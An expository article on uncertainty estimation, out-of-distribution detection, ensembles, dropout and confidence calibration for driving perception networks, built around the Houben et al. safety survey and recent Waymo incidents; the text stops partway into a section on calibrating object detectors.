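# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in the AI safety survey by Sebastian Houben and colleagues

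## The survey and its argument for uncertainty estimates

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), surveys methods for making deep neural networks safer, chiefly in automated driving. A deep neural network (DNN) is a model with many layers whose parameters come from training on data. In a driverless car, DNNs do much of the perception, turning camera images and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A network for object detection puts a box around each pedestrian or vehicle in an image and attaches a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. A network for semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. The rest of the car acts on these outputs, so an error such as a missed cyclist is worse when nothing in the output indicates a problem. Several parts of the survey deal with uncertainty estimates, which are meant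 to show when an output may be wrong.

The survey came out of KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. Volkswagen led the project, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute for data analysis and AI, coordinated the science. The other partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, and universities and research institutes. The partners wanted a method for building a safety argument, which is a structured, evidence-backed case that a system's remaining risk is acceptable.

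Sebastian Houben took over the project lead within Fraunhofer IAIS in early 2020 and became a professor at the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences in October 2021. The survey's preprint appeared in April 2021. A revised version opens *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, an open-access book published in 2022 and edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben. Fourteen chapters of new research follow the survey. Tim Fingscheidt writes in the preface that the idea for the book came from seeing a first draft of the survey.

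Houben is the first of 41 authors, so a statement in the survey is not necessarily his own view. The preprint lists the writers' names above each part. Houben wrote the introduction with Michael Mock, Timo Sämann, Gesina Schwalbe and Joachim Sicking. Mock introduced the chapter on uncertainty. Maram Akila wrote on Bayesian neural networks, and Sicking on Monte Carlo dropout and on ensembles; these methods compare many versions of a network and usually require a lot of computation. Fabian Küppers and Anselm Haselhoff covered calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Sujan Sai Gannamaneni and Matthias Rottmann covered how to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which the training data do not represent.

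These parts are among nine chapters of methods, which range from choosing training data to compressing finished networks. Houben and colleagues call a method a "safety mechanism" if it feasibly addresses one or more safety concerns about a DNN. They conclude that the safety argument for a complex system will often need several mechanisms, because most target a single weakness.

### What a network can be uncertain about

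In Mock's view, a network should return a distribution of answers for each image rather than a single answer. The mean of that distribution is the prediction, and the variance measures the uncertainty.

The variance has two sources. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right parameters, and more data can reduce it. For example, if a network has never been trained on pictures of horse-drawn carriages, adding some would help. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself, so it remains even with more data of the same kind. Sebastian Wirkert and Tim Wirtz, who wrote the survey's part on generative models, give the example of a BMW X7, which could be labeled a car or a van. If the people labeling images disagree, more pictures of the X7 will measure their disagreement more precisely but not resolve it.

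A standard identity in probability separates the two. Let W stand for the parameter settings that remain plausible after training, x for the input and y for the answer:

Var(y | x) = E_W[Var(y | x, W)] + Var_W(E[y | x, W])

The left-hand term of the sum is data uncertainty, the noise that each plausible network predicts in the answer, averaged over the networks. The right-hand term is model uncertainty, which is how much the networks' predictions differ.

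If two equally plausible networks both give "person" a probability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, all of it data uncertainty. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average and the total variance are unchanged, but data uncertainty accounts for only 0.0475 of the variance and disagreement between the networks for the other 0.2025. Only the second case suggests that the input is unlike the training data, but a single confidence of 0.5 doesn't distinguish it from the first. An ordinary network has only one setting of W, so this disagreement can't be measured, which is why there is interest in methods that produce several settings.

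In the survey's part on domains, Julia Rosenzweig starts from the usual assumption that training data and test data come from the same distribution. One common definition of a domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution P(X) over it; another uses the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels. Distribution shift is a difference between the domain a network was trained on and the domain where it is used. Changes in the weather, the camera set-up or the frequency of each class can cause it. Rosenzweig gives the example of a car that comes across a carnival or a cycling race. The scene differs strongly from the training data, and the network may make wrong predictions, with "potential safety issues if not detected in time".

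Distribution shift is a property of a whole collection of data, while being OOD is a property of a single input. A city with twice as many cyclists as the training city has a shifted distribution, even if each cyclist looks ordinary. An image of a man in a dragon costume is probably OOD in any city. An uncertainty estimate for a single image is more likely to detect the unusual costume than the increase in cyclists.

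### The argument, step by step

The case for uncertainty estimates in the survey comes down to four claims:

1. Training data cannot cover every situation that a car will meet.
2. DNNs attach too much confidence to their predictions, especially on unseen data.
3. A safety argument therefore has to examine how a network behaves on OOD data.
4. An uncertainty estimate makes it possible to throw out the outputs that deserve too little trust.

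These claims come from the survey's introduction, its chapter on datasets and its chapter on uncertainty, which were written by different people. Nobody in the survey connects them into a single argument, so the "therefore" is an interpretation.

The claim about coverage is the hardest to dispute. Gannamaneni and Rottmann write that training data "cannot realistically be large enough to capture all situations", and Rottmann adds that the world keeps changing, so even a complete data set would not stay complete. Experience with deployed cars fits this. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was expanding to at least 15 US cities in August 2026, and its cars kept meeting unexpected situations that they had no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November California ordered the company off the state's freeways. Waymo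 linked the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order shows that something as common as roadworks can still cause trouble for a company with more than 100 million driverless miles, though it does not by itself show that perception failed.

The survey's argument for uncertainty estimates depends heavily on the claim that neural networks are overconfident. If networks always assigned low confidence to inputs they couldn't handle reliably, their raw confidence would be enough, and more elaborate estimates would be unnecessary. The claim is empirical, and better networks could in principle make it out of date.

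Rottmann writes that safety arguments "require the analysis of how a model behaves" on OOD data. Engineers could do that analysis on a test bench before release, so this requirement does not by itself imply a detector that runs in the car. Other passages support one more directly. Rosenzweig's worry about noticing the carnival in time applies only while the car is on the road, and Gannamaneni and Rottmann call the detection of OOD samples "extremely important and beneficial" from a safety standpoint.

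Mock writes that the variance "opens the option for discarding network outputs with insufficient confidence", which is much weaker than requiring that they be discarded.

These passages do not state outright that a driving system needs reliable uncertainty estimates before anyone can use it safely. The closest text is a summary of the survey for a general audience, posted on the Lamarr Institute's site. *The path to secure AI* (Houben and Mock, 2021) calls a DNN's confidence "essential to select the best predictions and discard others" when the network is one component of a larger system. The abstract of the book version also gives that claim some support, since it describes safety concerns as properties that "preclude" deployment because nobody can assess the remaining risk.

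The survey's own introduction counts against the thesis. Its five authors say that poor confidence estimates prompted research on better uncertainty estimation, redundancy and formal verification. They present all three as responses to the same problem and give no sign that the other two depend on uncertainty estimation. A car with a lidar that detects what the camera network misses has some protection even if the network's confidence estimates are worthless. The thesis is therefore a somewhat generous interpretation of the survey. The text better supports a weaker version, that a safe system needs some way to detect when a network's output is untrustworthy, and that uncertainty estimates are a leading candidate.

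To be reliable enough for deciding which outputs to discard, an uncertainty estimate has to be right case by case, or at least group by group, and not only on average. Houben and Mock imagine a detector that finds every female pedestrian and no male ones. If the two groups are equally common, a confidence of 50% for every output is correct on average. But it is useless for discarding outputs, because it does not vary with the actual chance of error, so any threshold either keeps all the outputs or drops them all.

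In the closing discussion, Houben and colleagues write that the methods they survey "alone will not provide safe ML systems", and that future extensions will not either, because complex real-world contexts are difficult to quantify. For example, nobody can list everything that happens on a street, so nobody can fully measure how a network, or its uncertainty estimate, performs there. Houben and colleagues ask for practical experience with the methods, a tight safety argument built on the resulting evidence, and tests of that argument in varied situations.

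### What the car does next

Discarding an output can be unsafe, depending on what the output was. If a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3 and the software drops the box, the planner treats the road as empty. In object detection, the low-confidence output is often the one that should make a car slow down. Discarding it is safe only if the system then takes some other action, and the survey gives little detail about what that action should be.

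The survey does contain parts of an answer. Akila describes adding stereo cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and combining their data with the camera's. Gannamaneni and Rottmann suggest that an OOD detector could switch between a network for city streets and another for highways. Jonas Löhdefink and Rosenzweig discuss "observers", programs that monitor a network's inputs and outputs and can raise a warning when either drifts too far from the training distribution. The survey leaves open whether the car should respond to a warning by braking, pulling over or carrying on at half speed.

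In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, a later chapter of the book, Simon Burton, Christian Hellert and colleagues (2022) go further and ask what evidence would support an assurance case, their name for a safety argument covering a whole system. They begin with a contract for the network. In their example, the contract for a pedestrian detector is based on the assumption that pedestrians are between 50 and 250 cm tall and between 3 and 50 m away. Under those conditions, the detector must place its box within 20 cm of the true position, find every pedestrian who is less than half hidden, and report a confidence of at least 70% for a successful classification. A separate component checks the results over time and compares them with radar and lidar.

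The acceptance test takes confidence into account through what Houben and colleagues call the remaining accuracy rate, the share of inputs that yield a correct detection with confidence above the threshold. Their illustrative target is 95%, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. The other sensors and checks have to catch enough of these errors to make it sufficiently rare that the whole system misses a pedestrian.

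A backup helps only if it does not fail at the same moments as the main system. Hanno Gottschalk, Rottmann and Maida Saltagic discuss elsewhere in the book how networks trained for the same vision task make highly correlated mistakes, even when their training data and design are independent. So a second camera network is a weaker fallback than it would be if its errors were independent. Using different kinds of sensor reduces the problem to some extent.

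Burton and colleagues sort their evidence into four kinds: measured failure rates, tests for known weaknesses such as brittleness, measures taken during design, and controls that act while the car is driving. Uncertainty estimation and OOD detection belong with the controls. The chapter says that when perception degrades, such a control might hand the car back to a human driver or use other perception components. The first option is unavailable in a driverless taxi, and the chapter lists the need for a safe fallback among the factors that make effective monitoring hard to build.

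Using uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs assumes that uncertainty rises when inputs fall outside a network's training distribution. Houben and colleagues insist that developers test this assumption rigorously before relying on it. For an OOD detector, they want a test report on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs and a demonstration that the data used to build it were sufficient. Simpler signals can also help, such as a map that shows a car has left its approved area or a rain sensor that shows the weather has passed the permitted limit.

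Such evidence matters because of what the safety standards require. ISO 26262, the older functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as hardware faults and software bugs. A network that runs exactly as built and still overlooks the man in the dragon costume has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers this case. Burton and colleagues worked from a draft of it, which requires developers to find as many unsafe scenarios as they can and make them safe, keep the number of unknown ones as small as possible, and set a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard. The draft does not describe those criteria in detail, so the developer has to work out how good a run-time monitor must be.

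Interest has since moved towards safety after release. SafeTRANS, a German network for the safety of transport systems, wrote in a 2026 call for papers that newer approaches and regulations emphasise safe fallback mechanisms and monitoring in the field, including checks that a vehicle stays within its approved operating conditions. KI Absicherung's results were meant to contribute to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

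The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million and uses ISO/PAS 8800 as one of its reference standards. Its partners are developing a safety argument for a pedestrian detector that extends from planning to monitoring in use, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is working on ways to monitor a system's uncertainty estimates and use them to assess risk, according to its *Trustworthy autonomy*. The industry therefore still treats the survey's question as open and is funding further work on it.

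### A fleet that asked for help

Driverless cars can already ask a remote human for help when they are unsure, a fallback the survey does not discuss. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before going. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to the depots in waves.

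Human "fleet response" agents answer questions from the driving software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes the result more bluntly than the company does, reporting that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistance that handles each car separately may struggle to untangle them.

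None of this shows that a DNN produced a high uncertainty estimate. Waymo's account does not mention such estimates, and it describes the checks as a protocol adopted "out of an abundance of caution" in the early days of the service, which sounds more like a rule than a measurement. The case is still relevant to Mock's option of discarding doubtful outputs, because a system that defers uncertain cases needs someone to handle them. A company can staff a help desk for the average day, but a distribution shift such as a power cut or a snowstorm puts every car in the city into the same unfamiliar situation within minutes. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would produce a spike in requests for help at such times.

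Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars request help. It announced an update that gives them information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That seems sensible for power cuts, a problem Waymo now knows about. But in November 2026 it paused its San Francisco service again, after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

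## Bayesian approximations, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all produce many settings of a network's parameters and treat the differences between the resulting predictions as model uncertainty. They differ in how they obtain the settings and how much computation they need.

### Bayes' theorem over a network's parameters

Akila starts the survey's part on Bayesian networks from Bayes' theorem. With W for the parameters and D for the training data, it reads:

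p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

The prior, p(W), measures how plausible each setting of the weights W is before training. The likelihood, p(D | W), measures how well a setting accounts for the training data D. Multiplying them and dividing by p(D) gives the posterior, p(W | D), which measures how plausible each setting is after training.

Akila calls p(D) the "prior distribution" and notes that people typically ignore it. The later version, in the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, repeats the error. The prior is p(W), and p(D) is the evidence, a constant that makes the posterior add up to one. The error doesn't affect the equations, but a reader who took the sentence literally would think the prior can be ignored. Different priors can produce different posteriors from the same images.

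To make a prediction, a Bayesian network averages over every setting, weighted by the posterior:

⟨yᵏ⟩ = ∫ NN(x | W)ᵏ p(W | D) dW

Here NN(x | W) is the network's output for the input x. The mean is μ = ⟨y⟩ and the variance is σ² = ⟨y²⟩ − μ². Suppose there are only two settings, equally plausible beforehand, and the training data are three times as likely under the first as under the second. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the first gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. This variance comes only from differences between the settings' outputs, so it measures model uncertainty but not the noise in the data.

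A real DNN has millions of parameters. Even if each of a million parameters could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have more than 300,000 digits, so nobody can sum over them all. We also can't keep a few good settings and ignore the rest, because a huge number of very different settings fit the training data almost equally well. Akila concludes that no exact solution exists for DNNs and describes three ways to approximate the posterior.

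One approximation, used by Blundell and colleagues in 2015, treats every parameter as independent of the others and learns a separate distribution for each. This is a strong assumption. If the data fix only the sum of two weights, for example, a high value of one has to go with a low value of the other. Independent distributions can't represent this dependence, so they either miss many good pairs or include many bad ones.

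Another approach, which Ritter and colleagues took in 2018, starts from an ordinary trained network and estimates how quickly the loss (the error that training minimises) rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The more steeply the loss rises when a parameter changes, the more precisely the data determine that parameter. A full description of this curvature for a million parameters has a trillion entries, so the approach needs further approximations.

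Welling and Teh's 2011 method alters training so that it keeps sampling networks close to a minimum of the loss. The samples preserve some of the dependence between parameters, but they usually all come from around the same minimum. The curvature method has the same limitation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, turned it into a way to measure uncertainty:

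1. During training, switch off a random selection of the network's units for each image.
2. After training, keep the random switching on, where normal practice would turn it off.
3. Run the same image through the network many times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the spread as the model uncertainty.

The Bayesian justification goes as follows. Gal and Ghahramani define a family of distributions q(W), in which random columns of each weight matrix are set to zero. They then look for the member of the family that is closest to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a standard probabilistic model of unknown functions. That means minimising

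−∫ q(W) log p(Y | X, W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The left-hand term penalises a poor fit to the data. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. With a few approximations, this becomes the loss that engineers already minimise when they train with dropout and a penalty on large weights. The method therefore works on existing dropout networks without retraining.

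Sicking describes the random on-off variables as a prior on the network's activations, but in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation these variables are part of q, the approximation to the posterior, and the prior is on the weights. This matters because the engineer usually picks the dropout rate by hand, so an important part of the supposed posterior does not come from the data.

In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them on a point far outside the data. Standard dropout confidently predicted a senseless value. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was also senseless, but its wide spread showed that it was unreliable.

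Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so the answer takes no longer than usual. Sicking estimates that sampling multiplies the computation by 20 to 100. Both can be true because running the passes in parallel saves time without reducing the total computation, though a car has limited computing hardware. A common compromise is to apply dropout only in the last layer, so that the earlier layers run once and their result is reused. This lowers Sicking's estimate to 2 to 10 times the usual computation. But if the earlier layers encode a man in a costume as a bush, every pass starts from that same error.

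Sicking also warns that Monte Carlo dropout risks "over-confident false predictions", citing a 2016 paper by Ian Osband. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A proper posterior would narrow, because it treats repeated observations as more evidence. With a uniform prior, for example, the posterior standard deviation of a coin's unknown bias is about 0.14 after five heads and five tails, and about 0.016 after 500 of each. Dropout's spread can therefore be too wide as well as too narrow.

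Osband and colleagues admit that their result is "somewhat contrived". Real training sets grow by adding new images rather than copies, and new images change the weights and therefore the spread. Still, model uncertainty is supposed to be the part of the total uncertainty that more data can reduce, so an estimate that doesn't reliably shrink as data accumulate has a serious weakness.

One remedy is to learn the dropout rate during training, as Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) do in *Concrete Dropout*. They note that good calibration otherwise requires a search over many rates, which takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but say that it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

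### Splitting the uncertainty in five answers

Suppose five passes over one image give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.4. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. Five passes that all gave 0.65 would have the same mean but a standard deviation of zero.

Entropy offers another way to separate the two cases. For a yes-or-no question, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

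The binary entropy H(p) is zero when the network is certain and peaks at 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p = 0.5. The five passes have a mean of 0.65, and the entropy of that mean, 0.647 nats, represents the total uncertainty. The average of the five separate entropies, 0.439 nats, represents data uncertainty. The remaining 0.208 nats come from disagreement between the passes and represent model uncertainty. If all five passes gave 0.65, the total would still be 0.647 nats, but none of it would come from disagreement.

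In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) separated data uncertainty from model uncertainty to choose which examples a network should learn from next. The split helps because new labels are most useful where the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge.

Five passes are too few for a precise estimate. Without the pass that gave 0.2, the mean in the example rises to 0.76 and the variance between passes falls by almost half. A threshold on disagreement could therefore give different results for the same image depending on which units dropout switched off.

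### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task. The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). They train five networks by default, each with different random initial weights and the training examples in a different random order, and average the predicted probabilities. Every network trains on the whole training set. The older practice of giving each network a random resample made results worse in their experiments, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

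They also recommend that each network estimate the noise in its own answer. On a toy problem with 20 data points, this worked better than the common shortcut of training networks to give single values and using the variance between those values as the uncertainty. Averaging several networks helped most far from the training data, where a warning is most useful.

The usual explanation for why ensembles work is that the loss has many separate minima. Training starts from random parameters and settles in a nearby minimum, so different starts lead to different solutions. These may fit the training images equally well but give different predictions for an unfamiliar image. The networks in Monte Carlo dropout share most of their parameters, and Sicking describes their uncertainty estimates as less diverse than those of an ensemble. But different minima don't always give different predictions, since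 swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs.

Houben and colleagues call deep ensembles "equally simple and scalable" compared with dropout in one place and "resource-demanding" in another. The two descriptions are about different things. The recipe is simple and works for large networks, because the members train independently and need little change to the usual procedure. But the cost grows in proportion to the number of members. Taking an ordinary network as 1, the costs are roughly:

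| Method | Training | Storage | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 1 | 1 | 20 to 100 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | about 1 | 1 | 2 to 10 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On these figures, an ensemble takes more computation to train than full Monte Carlo dropout but less to run. It may still be too slow for a car. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a network needs 10 milliseconds per image, running five networks in sequence takes 50 milliseconds and twenty dropout passes take 200.

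Sicking lists several variants that need less computation. A snapshot ensemble needs only one training run, in which the learning rate rises and falls so that the network passes through several minima, and a copy is saved at each. This shortens training, but every copy still has to run on every image. Multi-head networks share most of their layers and split only near the output, so errors in the shared part affect all the heads. Distillation trains a single network to imitate the whole ensemble. That network takes much less computation to run but performs somewhat worse. If it learns only the average probabilities, it also loses the disagreement between the ensemble's members, so the five scattered answers in the example above become a single 0.65.

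### Are ensembles Bayesian?

The average of an ensemble's predictions has the same form as a sampled estimate of the Bayesian average, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the networks are draws from the posterior. Sicking calls ensembles the frequentist's approach to uncertainty, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present theirs as a non-Bayesian alternative. Osband and colleagues write that people usually regard training ensemble members on resampled data as a frequentist method, but that it can work well as an approximate posterior.

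They argue that such an ensemble lacks a proper prior, so its members might all happen to agree where there are no data. They therefore add the output of a random network that is never trained to the output of each member. Training makes these sums agree on the examples seen, while the random networks tend to keep them different elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that a version of the procedure gives exact Bayesian inference. Their experiments with neural networks are in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, so they don't show how well the idea works on street scenes.

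Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question whether methods should aim to be more Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and with enough data it concentrates on the best one. An ensemble keeps combining several models, which can work better when none of them is true. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to cope with distribution shift. This seems right, and for a car, coping with such shift matters more than whether the method is Bayesian. No setting of a camera network's parameters gives a true model of the street, so a method should be judged by whether its uncertainty rises when its predictions are wrong.

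On that test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that their ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout and were more uncertain about inputs from unfamiliar data sets. Sicking calls ensembles the state of the art for uncertainty, citing this work and a 2019 comparison under distribution shift by Snoek, Ovadia and colleagues. Lakshminarayanan co-wrote both papers, so the two sources are not fully independent. The 2016 experiments also used general classification and regression benchmarks, including the ImageNet image collection. Good results on these benchmarks do not establish that an ensemble will give high uncertainty when it makes mistakes in traffic.

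### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make in the same way. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often networks fail on the same images. They trained pairs of small networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and calculated the correlation between the networks' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

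When the two networks had the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the design of one network or the method of setting its starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation more, but it was still 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs when the data, designs and starting methods all differed.

If two networks each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then for small p the chance that both fail is approximately

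ρp + p²

If two networks each missed one pedestrian in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. With a correlation of 0.58, both would miss the same pedestrian about 580 times in a million, and the second network would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses. The correlation might be different for errors this rare, since the networks in the experiment misclassified about 10% of the letters and a third of the photographs.

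Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of five networks separately on the same letters, much as in a deep ensemble. All five networks in a group were wrong on about 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened for only a few letters in a million. Networks that are all wrong can still disagree, for example when one reads a "q" as a "g" and another reads it as an "a", and that disagreement gives a warning. But in a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a pedestrian is present, networks that are all wrong must agree, so there is no warning.

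The most worrying result is that when both networks were very confident and one was wrong, the other almost always was too. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the combined entropy of the two networks' outputs. In the highest-entropy group, the correlation between errors fell to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs when the networks had nothing in common. In the lowest-entropy group, where the networks were most confident, it was 0.99 or 1.0. There were probably few errors in this group, and some may be mislabelled images, but an ensemble is least likely to give a warning in these cases.

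Training networks to make different mistakes helped only a little. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for repeating the other network's error. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

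Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25, and their combined accuracy was 89%, compared with 82% for the best single network. This supports using different sensors in a car, but rotated digits are a poor substitute for camera and lidar data, and Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough would take about as much test data as directly proving the whole system safe, which they estimate would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images.

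## Calibrating a network's confidence

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need several predictions for each image. Calibration is cheaper, because it works with the single confidence that an ordinary network already produces. The aim is to make that number match how often the network is right. In the survey by Houben and colleagues, Fabian Küppers and Anselm Haselhoff call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

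P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.9, for example, 90 should be right.

Nobody can check this separately for every value of p, since a test set might contain only one prediction at exactly 0.8731. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), engineers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

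ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 0.9 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 with 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.075. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

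### Are networks still overconfident?

Küppers and Haselhoff cite Guo and colleagues for the claim that networks are overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a network with 110 layers and 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly and can then reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. In one run, the network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

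Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, published two months after the survey's preprint. They found that some of the newest, including Vision Transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a still newer generation is underconfident. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

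Hekler and colleagues suggest that cautious predictions may be an advantage in medicine. But if a car discards low-confidence bounding boxes, an underconfident detector would cause it to miss real pedestrians.

It is also doubtful that these results carry over to street scenes. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on skin images and then corrupted the test images, calibration got worse along with accuracy, as it had in older networks. They conclude that the newer networks were well calibrated on corrupted web photographs because they had been trained on vast amounts of similar data. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) still reports overconfidence in detectors for driving. So the survey's claim is out of date for neural networks in general, but it still holds for at least some of those used for driving.

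### Binning and scaling

Küppers and Haselhoff describe two families of calibration methods. Both use labelled images kept out of training to correct a trained network's confidence without changing the network.

Binning methods replace each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. In the example above, histogram binning would change every 0.9 to 0.75 and leave 0.6 as it is. Isotonic regression also learns the bin boundaries, with the constraint that the corrected value never falls as the original confidence rises.

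Scaling methods fit a smooth curve instead. They mostly work on the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with logit z, Platt scaling computes σ(az + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a and b are fitted to the held-out data. Beta calibration uses a different family of curves, designed for scores between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every logit by one number T.

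Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a logit of 4 and "no pedestrian" a logit of 1. Its confidence in a pedestrian is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.953

With T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0.5 and the confidence drops to 0.818. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence, which corrects an underconfident network.

Guo and colleagues found that this one parameter cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Histogram binning reduced it to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set.

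Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so every wrong answer stays wrong. If there is no pedestrian in the example, the network is still wrong, but with a confidence of 0.818 instead of 0.953. With two classes, the ranking of images by confidence doesn't change either. Discarding images below 0.818 after scaling removes the same images as discarding those below 0.953 before it. Scaling therefore doesn't make the network's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

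What scaling does provide is a number that software can weigh against costs. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose a rule of this kind. If missing an object is as bad as λ false alarms, the detector should keep a box whenever its probability p of being real satisfies

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1, and a calibrated detector's boxes at that score include nine false alarms for each real object. If the detector is overconfident and only 2% of the boxes scored at 0.1 are real, the car accepts 49 false alarms for each real object at that score. If the detector is underconfident, the car discards boxes worth keeping. Any λ above about 2.3 would keep the pedestrian reported at 0.3, which partly addresses the earlier worry about discarding that box.

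### Small boxes, large boxes and missed objects

Object detection needs its own definition of calibration because accuracy can't be computed from a detector's output, which omits the candidate boxes that the detector correctly rejected. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) instead use precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by more than a chosen amount.

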